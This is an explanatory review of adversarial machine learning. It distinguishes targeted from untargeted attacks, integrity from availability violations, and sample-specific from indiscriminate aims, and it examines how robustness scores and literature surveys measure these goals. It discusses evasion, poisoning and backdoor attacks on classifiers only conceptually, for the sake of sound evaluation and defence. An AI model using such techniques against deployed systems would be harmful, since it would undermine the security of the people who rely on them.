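# Targeted and untargeted attacks on machine learning: which attacker goals were measured

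## The goals an attacker can have and the names given to them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and of how to build systems that resist these attempts. Attackers differ in the failure they want. For example, an office door might open when a camera system recognises a member of staff. A thief wants the system to mistake him for the manager, whose face opens every room. A dismissed employee, whose face sets off an alarm, only wants to go unrecognised, whether the system takes her for a colleague or for a stranger. A saboteur wants the door to turn everyone away. A door that usually stops the thief may still fail against the other two, and a test designed around the thief would not reveal this.

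In face recognition, the thief's goal is called impersonation and the employee's is called dodging. In computer security, the saboteur's goal is called denial of service. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attack that used a printed pair of eyeglass frames for either impersonation or dodging. The document, also known as NIST AI 100-2, is the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, and its latest edition dates from March 2025.

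### Basic terms

The program behind the door is a classifier. It takes an input x, here a photograph, and returns a label f(x) from a fixed list. The correct label is y. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are internal numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the model's answers fit a large set of labelled examples.

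An attacker can interfere before or after training. Poisoning means changing the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. Evasion means altering the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. An altered input x′ that makes the model err is called an adversarial example.

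Tests of evasion limit how much an attacker may change the input, because anyone can change a classifier's answer by swapping one photograph for another. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and the distance d(x, x′) between the original and the altered input must not exceed it. Often d is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8. Biggio and Roli (2017) explain in *Wild Patterns* that a limit on the largest pixel change produces a faint alteration of the whole image, while a limit on the sum of all changes produces a few strongly altered pixels that look like grains of salt and pepper. They also advise testers to raise the budget step by step and plot the results as a curve, because one model can be more robust than another to weak attacks but less robust to strong ones.

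The attacker's knowledge matters as much as what the attacker may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, and can compute how a small change to each pixel would shift each score. This is a strong assumption about any real attacker, but Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a test against the worst case. An attacker without such access can send the model queries and study its answers, or can try a transfer attack, which means computing the adversarial example on a different model and hoping that it also works on the target model.

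Two scores summarize most experiments. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but only 400 of those after an attacker has altered them. Robust accuracy is 40%. If the attacker wanted any error, the success rate over the 950 is 550/950, or about 58%. If the attacker wanted every face identified as the manager's, the success rate is the share identified that way, which can't be calculated from the number still labeled correctly.

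A success rate therefore means little unless the attacker's goal is stated. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reports a 97.10% success rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for an attack that had to turn each digit into a particular other digit. The attack altered 4.02% of the input features on average. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a later survey by the same group, cites 89.4% for a different, quicker attack on MNIST, where any wrong digit counted as a success. These rates can't be used to rank the attacks because the goals and the limits on the change were different.

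Robust accuracy always measures how often the model still gives the correct label under attack, but the attack may have had a narrower aim than causing any error. Biggio and Roli plot the accuracy of a robot's vision system, which sorts pictures into 28 household objects, while an attacker alters each picture to make the system label it as one chosen wrong object. Any wrong label lowers the accuracy, even though the attacker was aiming for a particular one rather than the easiest to cause. A reader therefore has to know both what the attack was trying to do and what the score counted.

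### Three questions about a goal

An attacker's goal has three parts that can vary separately: the security property the attack violates, the inputs or people it affects, and the wrong output the attacker wants.

Security engineers usually classify attacks by the security property they violate. An integrity violation gets a harmful input or action accepted while the system otherwise works normally. An availability violation makes the system useless, slow or costly for its legitimate users. Most taxonomies add privacy violations, in which the attacker steals information about the model or its training data, and which need not involve a wrong output. For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system, for instance to obtain harmful instructions.

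An attack is sample-specific if the attacker wants to affect particular inputs or victims, and indiscriminate if any input, user or service will do. Many goals fall between the two, such as affecting all of one firm's mail rather than a single email or anything in the inbox.

The wanted output is the part that can be stated most exactly. An untargeted attack succeeds if

f(x′) ≠ y,

that is, if the model returns anything but the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if

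f(x′) = t,

where t is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Both conditions come with the same budget, d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The two conditions lead to different computations. In the formulation of Biggio and Roli, where s(k) is the score the model gives label k, the untargeted attacker tries to maximize the gap between the best-scoring wrong label and the correct label y, max s(wrong) − s(y). The targeted attacker tries to maximize the gap between the chosen label t and its highest-scoring rival, s(t) − max s(other). Either attack succeeds once its gap is above zero. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with three classes of points on a plane, blue, red and green. Starting from a blue point, the untargeted attack crosses into red, the nearest class. An attack that targets green has to move the point in another direction and may reach the limit on how far it can be moved before getting there.

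Some goals fit neither condition. Papernot and colleagues listed four aims in 2015. The mildest is to lower the model's confidence without necessarily changing its label, which can be enough to evade an intrusion detector that raises the alarm only above a certain confidence. The second is misclassification into any other class, which is the untargeted case. The other two are both targeted. In one, the attacker creates an input from scratch that the model assigns to the chosen class, such as a field of noise that a network labels a television. In the other, the attacker alters a given input, such as a picture of a vehicle, so that the network labels it an ostrich.

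The ostrich example comes from Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example". Later accounts disagree about whether their attack was targeted. Biggio and Roli describe it as a search for the smallest change that gives a different label, which is untargeted. Papernot and colleagues, in their 2016 survey, include a chosen label in the formula, and Vassilev and colleagues also describe the attack as aiming at a target class. The ostrich example fits the targeted reading. So, at least for deep networks, this line of research began with targeted attacks, although people often accuse it of studying "any error".

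The answers to the three questions can occur in any combination. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that poisoning aimed at a specific error can violate integrity or availability, and can affect chosen victims or everybody. In an example from the 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues, an attacker shows a self-driving car an image that makes it stop immediately. The attack causes one particular reaction in one car, yet it blocks a motorway for all the traffic behind.

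### What counts as an attack on availability

The taxonomies grew out of work on spam filters and intrusion detectors, and their early definitions reflect that. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed the taxonomy that later authors extended. The fuller version in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) has three axes: the attacker's influence (whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs that arrive later), the security violation, and the specificity of the attack. None of these axes covers which output the attacker wants, because a spam filter has only two classes and a wrong output can only be the other class.

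Barreno and colleagues link the type of security violation to the type of error. In a filter that flags harmful inputs, a false negative is a harmful input that gets through, and they class attacks that produce false negatives as integrity attacks. A false positive is a harmless input that the filter blocks, and availability attacks work "usually via false positives". In their example, a merchant wants a rival's customers blocked as intruders.

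In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues, largely the same group, kept the axes, added privacy, and changed the definition of availability. They define an availability attack as one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes effectively unusable, but a few lines later they return to the earlier idea of blocking harmless inputs as false positives. The two definitions cover different attacks, as their own experiments with the spam filter SpamBayes show. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails full of ordinary words, and a filter trained on them treats ordinary mail as spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, found that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless, so this attack meets both definitions. The focused attack blocks one expected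 message, such as a competitor's order, and leaves the rest of the inbox alone. Huang and colleagues also class it as an availability attack, although it meets only the definition based on blocking harmless inputs.

Tying availability to false positives has another weakness, because the meaning of "positive" depends on the system. In a spam filter, a positive is a message to block, but in face recognition it is a match, so a false positive at an office door lets a stranger in. Papernot and colleagues therefore count false positives in face recognition as attacks on integrity, the reverse of the rule for spam. At the door, false rejections threaten availability.

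Their 2016 survey defines attacks by their effects rather than by error counts. Integrity attacks induce outputs of the attacker's choosing, while availability attacks reduce the quality, speed or accessibility of the system. They remark that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation". Whether 30% wrong answers make a system unusable does depend on what its users do with the answers and whether they have an alternative. Huang and colleagues had already noted that a user whose filter keeps blocking legitimate mail will probably switch it off, which lets the spam through as well. An attack on availability can therefore lead indirectly to an integrity violation.

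Muñoz-González and colleagues and Biggio and Roli likewise define availability by the harm to legitimate users. However, Biggio and Roli's chart of known attacks lists only poisoning under availability and leaves the space for attacks on a finished model empty. Barreno and colleagues had already given an example of such an attack, the flooding of an inbox. NIST's current definition, given by Vassilev and colleagues, describes an availability breakdown as a disruption of other users' timely and reliable access. It includes energy-latency attacks, in which the attacker submits inputs that increase the model's computing time and power use. Every label may be correct during such an attack, so an availability violation under this definition can occur without raising the model's error rate.

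### The two meanings of "targeted"

The word "targeted" has caused more confusion than "availability" because both of its meanings are in common use. In the older meaning, used by Barreno and colleagues, a targeted attack concentrates on a particular input, and its opposite is an indiscriminate attack. In the newer meaning, used by Papernot and colleagues in 2015, a targeted misclassification is one into a particular output class, and its opposite is misclassification into any class.

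The two senses can classify the same attack in opposite ways. If someone poisons the door's training data so that anyone wearing a certain badge passes as the manager, the attack is indiscriminate in the older sense, because it works for any wearer, but targeted in the newer sense. If an enemy of one employee wants the door to misread that employee's face in any way, the attack is targeted in the older sense but untargeted in the newer one.

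Muñoz-González and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding a separate category, error specificity, because with more than two classes, misclassifying a sample "does not have a unique meaning". An attack is error-specific if it needs a particular wrong class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. They kept the older sense of "targeted" and "indiscriminate", and explained in a footnote that they did not follow the 2015 paper's naming because it is easy to confuse with the earlier taxonomies. Biggio and Roli, who also co-wrote the poisoning paper, adopted the same three-part scheme and repeated the footnote almost word for word.

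Their proposal did not become standard. Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted" in both senses in the NIST taxonomy, whose stated aims include standardizing terminology. Their chapter on evasion defines a targeted attack as one where the attacker selects the adversarial example's class, while their chapter on poisoning defines it as one that changes the model's prediction on a small number of chosen samples. They also introduce evasion in general as changing a sample's classification to a class of the attacker's choice, which would make all evasion targeted in the newer sense, and only afterwards mention that such attacks can be untargeted.

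The simplest remedy is to use "targeted" and "untargeted" only for the output, as the image-classification literature does, and to call an attack on particular inputs "sample-specific". NIST's "targeted poisoning" then becomes sample-specific poisoning, and whether the poisoner also wanted a particular wrong label remains open in each case.

Nobody needed the extra category for about a decade, because research concentrated on classifiers with only two labels. A classifier with K labels can be wrong about a given input in K − 1 ways, so a digit recogniser has nine possible wrong answers for each picture, while a filter that knows only "spam" and "legitimate" has one. If x is spam, then f(x′) ≠ "spam" and f(x′) = "legitimate" are the same condition, and an untargeted attack on the message is also a targeted one. The same is true of malware detectors that sort programs into malicious and benign.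 A taxonomy of attacks on such systems could therefore leave out the wanted output without losing any information.

The axis for security violations gives the direction of the error. In a two-class filter, an attacker who wants a false negative wants a harmful input to be classified as harmless. When Huang and colleagues give "any false negative" as the aim of an indiscriminate attacker, "any" refers to the messages, because the wrong output is already fixed. When a classifier must distinguish ten digits or a thousand kinds of object, the direction of the error no longer determines the wrong output.

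Barreno and colleagues restricted their analysis to two classes and left the extension to more classes for future work. They argued that the analysis of errors does not generalise easily and that most security systems make a single basic distinction anyway. SpamBayes did not fit neatly into two classes because it has a third label, "unsure". In their graphs of the poisoning attacks, Huang and colleagues drew one line for legitimate mail that the filter marked as spam and another for legitimate mail that it marked as either spam or unsure. The first line measures one specific error and the second measures any error, a distinction that was not named in that area of research until six years later.

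The table classifies five attacks by all three questions. The two uses of the eyeglass frames differ only in the output. The focused attack on a spam filter and the general poisoning of a classifier have only the property they violate in common.

| Attack | Property violated | Inputs or victims affected | Wrong output wanted | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed eyeglass frames, worn to pass as a chosen person | Integrity | Sample-specific: the wearer's own face | Targeted: the chosen person | Vassilev and colleagues |
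| Printed eyeglass frames, worn to go unrecognised | Integrity | Sample-specific: the wearer's own face | Untargeted: anyone else, or no match | Vassilev and colleagues |
| Training emails that make a spam filter block one expected message | Availability | Sample-specific: that message | Targeted: "spam", the only wrong label if the filter has two | Huang and colleagues |
| A backdoor that makes a stop sign with a trigger read as a speed-limit sign | Integrity | Indiscriminate: any stop sign that carries the trigger | Targeted: "speed limit" | Biggio and Roli |
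| Poisoned training data that raise a multi-class model's overall error | Availability | Indiscriminate: any input | Untargeted: any wrong label | Muñoz-González and colleagues |

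## What a score for one goal implies about another

A test usually measures one attacker goal, but a reader may be worried about another. For attacks on a trained model, simple arithmetic limits how far the scores for the two goals can differ. This limit assumes an ideal attacker, who finds a successful alteration whenever the perturbation budget permits one. It does not apply to poisoning, where the goals can rank differently in difficulty.

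### From one wrong label to any wrong label

A wrong label t is reachable from an input x if some altered input x′ within the budget gives f(x′) = t. An ideal targeted attacker succeeds on x exactly when the chosen label is reachable. An ideal untargeted attacker succeeds exactly when at least one wrong label is reachable. The set U of inputs open to an untargeted attack is therefore the union of the sets open to each targeted attack:

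U = T(1) ∪ T(2) ∪ … ∪ T(K − 1),

where K is the number of labels and T(i) is the set of inputs from which the i-th wrong label is reachable. At the office door, any change that makes the system take an employee for the manager also hides who she is. A change that hides her may only make her look like someone without a key.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats an untargeted attack as running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input.

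Let u be the untargeted success rate and r(t) the success rate for target t. Since U contains every one of the targeted sets, u is at least as large as the largest r(t). Since every input in U belongs to at least one of those sets, u is at most their sum:

max r(t) ≤ u ≤ min(1, Σ r(t)).

These bounds can be far apart. Suppose a recogniser correctly labels 1,000 pictures of the digit seven before any attack and, for each of the nine wrong digits, an attacker can make it output that digit on 100 of the pictures. If the same 100 pictures are vulnerable to every target, the untargeted success rate is 10%. If no picture is vulnerable to more than one target, the rate is 90%. If vulnerability to each target is independent of the others, the rate is about 61% (1 − 0.9⁹). A 10% success rate for each target therefore doesn't show whether the model withstands most untargeted attacks or few of them.

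With 1,000 classes, each input has 999 wrong labels. If an attacker can reach each wrong label from 10% of the inputs, untargeted success can be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how much those inputs overlap. Even if the attacker can reach each one from only 0.1% of the inputs, untargeted success can be as high as 99.9%. So an attacker with a very low targeted success rate may still be able to cause some error on almost every input.

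The reverse inference is just as loose. Adding up all the targeted rates counts each vulnerable input once for every wrong label reachable from it. If m is the average number of reachable wrong labels per vulnerable input, then Σ r(t) = u × m, and an attacker who picks a wrong label at random succeeds at the rate

u × m / (K − 1).

If untargeted attacks succeed on half the inputs of a 1,000-class model, the success rate for random targets can be anywhere from 0.05%, if each vulnerable input can be pushed to only one wrong label, to 50%, if each can be pushed to all 999. The rate for one particular label can be anywhere from zero to 50%. All these figures coincide only when there are two classes.

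### What counts as a strong result

Causing a model to give a chosen wrong label is a stronger result for an attacker than causing any error, because a successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted goal. A defender shows more by resisting untargeted attacks, since a model that never gives a wrong label also never gives the particular one an attacker wants.

*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) proves that non-targeted robustness implies targeted robustness, using definitions that allow for a small rate of failure, δ. Suppose an attacker alters photographs of pandas, and consider only those that a person would still recognise as a panda. The model has targeted robustness against "gibbon" if it answers "gibbon" with probability at most δ. It has non-targeted robustness if it answers "panda" with probability at least 1 −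 δ. All the wrong answers together then have a probability of at most δ, so "gibbon" can't have more. The converse fails, because a model with ten classes could give each of the nine wrong answers only 5% of the time and still be wrong 45% of the time. Kawamoto remarks that non-targeted attacks are easier to mount but harder to defend against.

The same targeted experiment can be strong evidence for an attack and weak evidence for a defence. If a new attack can make a classifier label pandas as gibbons on demand, no separate test is needed to show that it can cause errors. But a defence that prevents this specific error may still let an attacker make the classifier label pandas as something else, such as bears.

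Robust accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs protected from a particular harmful error, because if an attacker can't cause any wrong label on an input, they can't cause the harmful one. The actual share may be much larger. A model with a robust accuracy of 40% could be completely immune to the error the defender fears.

The bound holds for the true robust accuracy, which testers rarely know. They count an input as robust when their attack program fails on it, but the program may have missed an alteration that would have worked. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value and may give a false sense of security.

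Robust accuracy averaged over all inputs can also hide a weakness on one class. If stop signs make up 2% of a test set, an attacker might be able to make a model with 60% robust accuracy classify every one of them as a speed-limit sign, which would barely change the average. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. The useful figure is then the robust accuracy on malicious programs alone.

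### How robust accuracy can rank models wrongly

A lower bound can hold for each of two models and still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a carmaker tests two sign recognisers on the same 1,000 photographs of stop signs, and both classify every photograph correctly before the attack. The dangerous error is classifying a stop sign as "speed limit", because the car would drive on. If the output is "give way", the car at least slows down.

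| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from which any wrong label is reachable | 400 | 600 |
| Photographs from which "speed limit" is reachable | 300 | 50 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Share protected from the dangerous error | 70% | 95% |

A buyer who goes by robust accuracy would choose model A, even though an attacker can cause six times as many dangerous misreadings on it. The numbers are invented, but for any model, the success rate for one particular error can lie anywhere between zero and the untargeted rate. The ranges for two models always overlap, so robust accuracy alone can't show which is safer against that error, unless one of them withstands every attack.

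Tests of real models have produced a milder version of this. Gowal and colleagues compared two networks from the same research group for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One network had extra layers designed to remove noise, and the group had found it stronger against attacks with randomly chosen targets. Under a strong untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, Gowal and colleagues found the two networks equally robust. They note that the results need not conflict, and suggest that the denoising network has fewer "confusing classes", meaning wrong labels that an attacker can reach from a given image. In terms of the formula above, the extra layers would have lowered m while leaving u about the same. That does little for a buyer worried about any error, but it may help a good deal if the buyer is worried about one particular label, depending on which labels became unreachable.

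### The choice of target

A targeted test needs a rule for picking the target, and the rule can matter more than the model. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases. In the average case, the tester picks a wrong label at random. In the other two, the tester tries every wrong label as the target and reports the result for the easiest (best case) or the hardest (worst case). "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view.

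For an ideal attacker, a best-case targeted attack succeeds on the same inputs as an untargeted attack, because the easiest wrong label is reachable whenever any wrong label is. A worst-case attack succeeds only if every wrong label is reachable from the input. The success rate for the hardest target therefore never exceeds the rate for a random target, which never exceeds the rate for the easiest target.

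Carlini and Wagner found that the success rate of the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that shifts every pixel by the same amount in a single step, depended heavily on the target class. Against the same MNIST model, it succeeded on 100% of the images with the easiest target, 42% with a random target and 0% with the hardest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rates were 99%, 51% and 1%. Carlini and Wagner tried steps of different sizes and counted a failure only if none of them worked, so a tight limit on the size of the change doesn't explain the failures.

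Their own, slower attacks reached every target on every image, again with no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the rule for choosing the target affected how much change was needed, not the success rate. Measured by straight-line distance, the hardest target needed about twice as much change as the easiest on MNIST, three times as much on CIFAR-10 and seven times as much on an ImageNet network. When they counted altered pixels instead, an ImageNet image needed 48 on average for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest.

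It is not entirely clear how Carlini and Wagner chose the labels for their ImageNet results. They say they saved time by taking the easiest and hardest of 100 randomly drawn labels, but they head the columns of results "untargeted" and "least likely", which would be different rules. Drawing only 100 labels can also miss vulnerable images when a test sets a fixed budget. If only one of the 999 wrong labels is reachable from an image, the sample will include it about one time in ten. The rest of the time, the tester will record the image as safe.

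A claim of "99.9% targeted robustness" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the target labels were chosen. In the earlier example of a 1,000-class model, where each wrong label is reachable from a different 0.1% of the inputs, targeted robustness can correctly be reported as 99.9% for a random target, 100% for the hardest target or 0.1% for the easiest.

A real attacker's purpose determines the target label, so the attacker may not match any of the three rules. The thief at the office door wants to be recognized as the manager, and whether the manager's face is an easy or a hard target depends on the thief's own face. An attacker who would accept any of several labels has an easier task than one who needs a single label, but never an easier task than one who accepts any error.

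### Why measured scores can break the rule

In published experiments, targeted attacks sometimes find more errors than untargeted ones, which seems to contradict the inequality. This happens because attack programs can miss errors that exist. Most start from a random point within the budget and repeatedly change the pixels in whatever direction most improves a numerical objective. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The search can stop at a point that no small change improves, even when a better point exists elsewhere within the budget.

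Gowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with an input that has a single number, which the attacker can move left or right within a fixed limit. There are three labels, one of them correct. Moving right brings the first wrong label's score closer to the correct label's, but not above it within the limit. Moving left can raise the second wrong label's score above the correct label's. An untargeted search tries to raise whichever wrong label is ahead, so if it starts in the right half, it moves to the right-hand edge and fails. With two random starts, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. An attacker who instead runs one search for each wrong label succeeds every time, because the search for the second label moves left from any starting point.

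Gowal and colleagues repeated the exercise with a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two starts, the untargeted search found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. Where only one wrong label was reachable, the figure fell to 92.39%. A separate search for each wrong label found an error every time one existed. They also prove that this second method always works for linear models, provided the permitted inputs form a convex set, one without dents or holes. The gap between two given labels' scores then rises steadily in one direction, so a search can't get stuck, but the gap between the correct label's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong label can have a separate peak for each wrong label.

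Neural networks that have learned to resist attacks often behave almost linearly near the images being attacked. On one such CIFAR-10 network, Gowal and colleagues measured an accuracy of 44.51% under untargeted PGD and 44.05% when they used the same computing time to target each wrong label in turn. On an MNIST network that was much less smooth, the untargeted attack did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for the targeted one. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a larger difference for a CIFAR-10 model, with an accuracy of 61.10% under untargeted PGD and 56.30% when the attack tried every class, though trying every class took more computation. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which describes the AutoAttack test suite, also favours targeted attacks.

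These results don't contradict the inequality. A program that tries each wrong label in turn and accepts any error is still an untargeted attack, with a different search method. Carlini and colleagues add that many untargeted programs lower the model's confidence in the correct label, while targeted ones raise its confidence in another. These aren't exact opposites, so they advise testers to try both. If a targeted attack has a higher success rate than an untargeted one on the same model, inputs and budget, the untargeted search must have missed errors that exist. Counting an input as broken if any attack broke it corrects for this, and Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring a defence this way when it has faced several attacks.

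### The dispute over which kind is "stronger"

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and leave them out of their study. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that targeted attacks are "much weaker". In *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, Lindqvist (2021) treats these claims as conflicting, tests them and agrees with the competition report.

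The two claims are compatible because Carlini and Wagner compare what an attacker has achieved after a success, while Kurakin and colleagues compare how often attacks succeed. A harder attack achieves more when it succeeds, but it succeeds less often. In Google Brain's 2017 competition, entrants had to fool defences they could neither inspect nor query. An untargeted entry earned a point for any wrong label, but a targeted entry earned one only for the label the organisers had assigned. The best scores were 0.78 for untargeted attacks and 0.40 for targeted ones, the order one would expect.

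Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "worst case". Kurakin and colleagues report that every targeted attack had a worst score of zero, meaning it scored zero against the defence that resisted it best. Lindqvist reads this as a finding about worst-case targets in Carlini and Wagner's sense, but the competition did not measure those.

Lindqvist's own experiment gave each image a random target and recorded how far the classifier's accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced it from 84.3% to 44.9% with random targets and to 10.9% without a target. These figures measure both attacks on the untargeted goal, not how often the targeted one reached its label. Some of the results also suggest that the targeted searches weren't working properly. Carlini and Wagner's straight-line-distance attack left accuracy at 84.0% with random targets, and a variant meant to produce more confident errors raised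 it to 85.7%. In the original study, the attack hit every random target on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which would have brought accuracy to zero. An attack with no limit on the change should eventually always succeed, and Carlini and colleagues advise testers to treat a failure as a sign that they applied the attack incorrectly.

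## What surveys of papers and records of real attacks show

The gap between the two scores matters in practice only if researchers test one goal and attackers pursue another. Critics of the field often claim that papers measured "any error" while real attackers want something specific. Checking this claim requires counting the goals in published papers and the goals of people who have attacked working systems. Several groups have made partial counts of the papers, but there is much less evidence on attackers.

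### Goals in the published papers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) started from 1,549 papers presented at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and reviewed the 88 that attacked or defended machine-learning systems. Of these 88, 52% dealt with evasion. Images were used in the experiments of 63%, while only 5% included experiments on malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five tested a system in real use.

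These figures show that researchers preferred images to the data that security companies handle, although the share of papers using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to about 50% in 2021. They don't show which errors the researchers counted. The survey's twelve questions about each paper cover matters such as the type of data, the cost of the attack and what the attacker knows. The survey lists the attacker's goal as one of the four parts of a threat model, but none of the questions covers whether an attack was targeted or untargeted, or whether it violated integrity or availability. The closest question sorts papers into evasion, poisoning, model stealing and membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data). Evasion, the largest group, can be targeted or untargeted, so neither its 52% share nor the 63% share for images shows how many papers counted any error as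 a success.

Apruzzese and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers use "evasion" for any misclassification caused after training, while security practitioners use it to mean getting a malicious input classified as benign. Only the practitioners' meaning specifies which wrong output the attacker wants. Two people can therefore agree that half the papers study evasion but have different attacker goals in mind.

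Other reviews do record the goal of each attack, and the results depend heavily on the kind of data. For images, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists 28 representative attacks, with one column for untargeted and one for targeted. Counting the entries gives 8 attacks that are untargeted only, 13 that are targeted only and 7 that can be either. Serban, Poll and Visser call the two goals about equally common. This suggests that the people who invented attacks on image classifiers did not neglect targeted ones.

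However, a catalogue of methods can't show how later researchers used them. It gives each attack one row, whether thousands of papers ran it or nobody ran it again. It also records only the goal its compilers associated with each method, so the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent are both listed as untargeted only. But Carlini and Wagner ran the first with chosen targets, and Gowal and colleagues did the same with the second. The benchmarks largely determined which goal a typical evaluation scored, and this catalogue does not cover them.

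The count that best fits the critics' claim comes from tabular data, meaning records with fixed fields such as loan applications or network connections. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found 61 attacks in 53 papers. Of these attacks, 38 were untargeted only, 14 were targeted only and 9 could be either. They suggest three reasons for the imbalance: untargeted attacks are easier to implement and study, causing any failure is an attacker's minimum goal, and the two goals are the same when a model has only two classes.

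The third reason, which also applies to spam filters, may account for most of it. In the tabular review, 40 of the 53 classification attacks involved only two classes. *Security Matters* (2018), an earlier survey, notes that intrusion detection is also mostly a two-class problem. The tabular review doesn't break down the untargeted attacks by number of classes. If the 38 untargeted attacks followed the same proportions as the full set, only about 9 would have involved a model with more than two classes.

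Dyrmishi and colleagues also define the attack success rate as the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. This counts any error as a success, although 23 of the 61 attacks can aim at a chosen label. For those 23, the rate would combine examples given the chosen label with examples given a different wrong label.

By contrast, *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) lists 18 attacks on systems that transcribe speech or identify speakers, and 17 of them are targeted. This is because someone attacking a voice assistant wants it to carry out a particular command. In the paper's example, a recording of the word "lock" has to be transcribed as "open". Transcribing it as "clock" would be an error, but it would not help the attacker.

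The only untargeted attack on Abdullah and colleagues' list, which its inventors tested over telephone lines, is also the only one that assumes no knowledge of the system. Their example of an attacker with so little knowledge is someone who knows that a surveillance system is transcribing their calls. Any wrong transcript will satisfy this person, so the untargeted goal is the realistic one in this voice form of dodging.

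| Review | Attacks on | Total | Untargeted only | Targeted only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serban and colleagues | Image classifiers | 28 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Tabular models | 61 | 38 | 14 | 9 |
| Abdullah and colleagues | Speech systems | 18 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

The columns add up to 47 attacks that are only untargeted and 44 that are only targeted. I wouldn't read much into how close these totals are, because the reviews used different inclusion rules and most of the tabular attacks may not belong in either group.

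Larger collections don't sort attacks by goal. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) gathered 164 attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker can't see inside the model. They define both goals at the start, but sort the attacks by four other features: whether the attacker can send queries, how much detail the model returns, and the quality and quantity of the data the attacker already has.

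*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a dataset of published attacks, built to help companies estimate their risks. The dataset covers papers since 2010 from prominent conferences and journals, with a separate record for each variant of an attack. Integrity attacks make up more than 80% of the records. Availability attacks make up 4%, though their share is higher in computer networking (14%) and cybersecurity (7%). This is the clearest sign that researchers have paid little attention to attackers who want to make a system useless.

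A language model extracted the FRAME records, and when Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand, they gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. Errors on that scale could noticeably change a category that holds only 4% of the data. The integrity category includes any attack that aims at incorrect predictions, so it covers both the thief who wants to pass as the manager and the dismissed employee who wants to pass as anybody else. Shapira and colleagues don't give separate figures for targeted and untargeted attacks.

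No full census of attacker goals in the literature appears to exist. Settling the question would require recording, for each experiment, what the attack tried to achieve, what the score counted, and how many labels the model had. For now, the claim that research measured "any error" has reasonable support for some kinds of data but conflicts with the evidence for speech.

### Incident reports and phishing pages

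Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for attacks outside the laboratory. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that in August 2022 held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned 2 results and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. They conclude that few reported incidents involve the attacks that papers usually describe.

The search reflects the words used in reports more than how often such attacks happen. A journalist who writes that a fraudster fooled a face scanner is unlikely to use the term "targeted" or "untargeted". Even a complete search would find only incidents that somebody had noticed, recognised as a failure of AI and reported.

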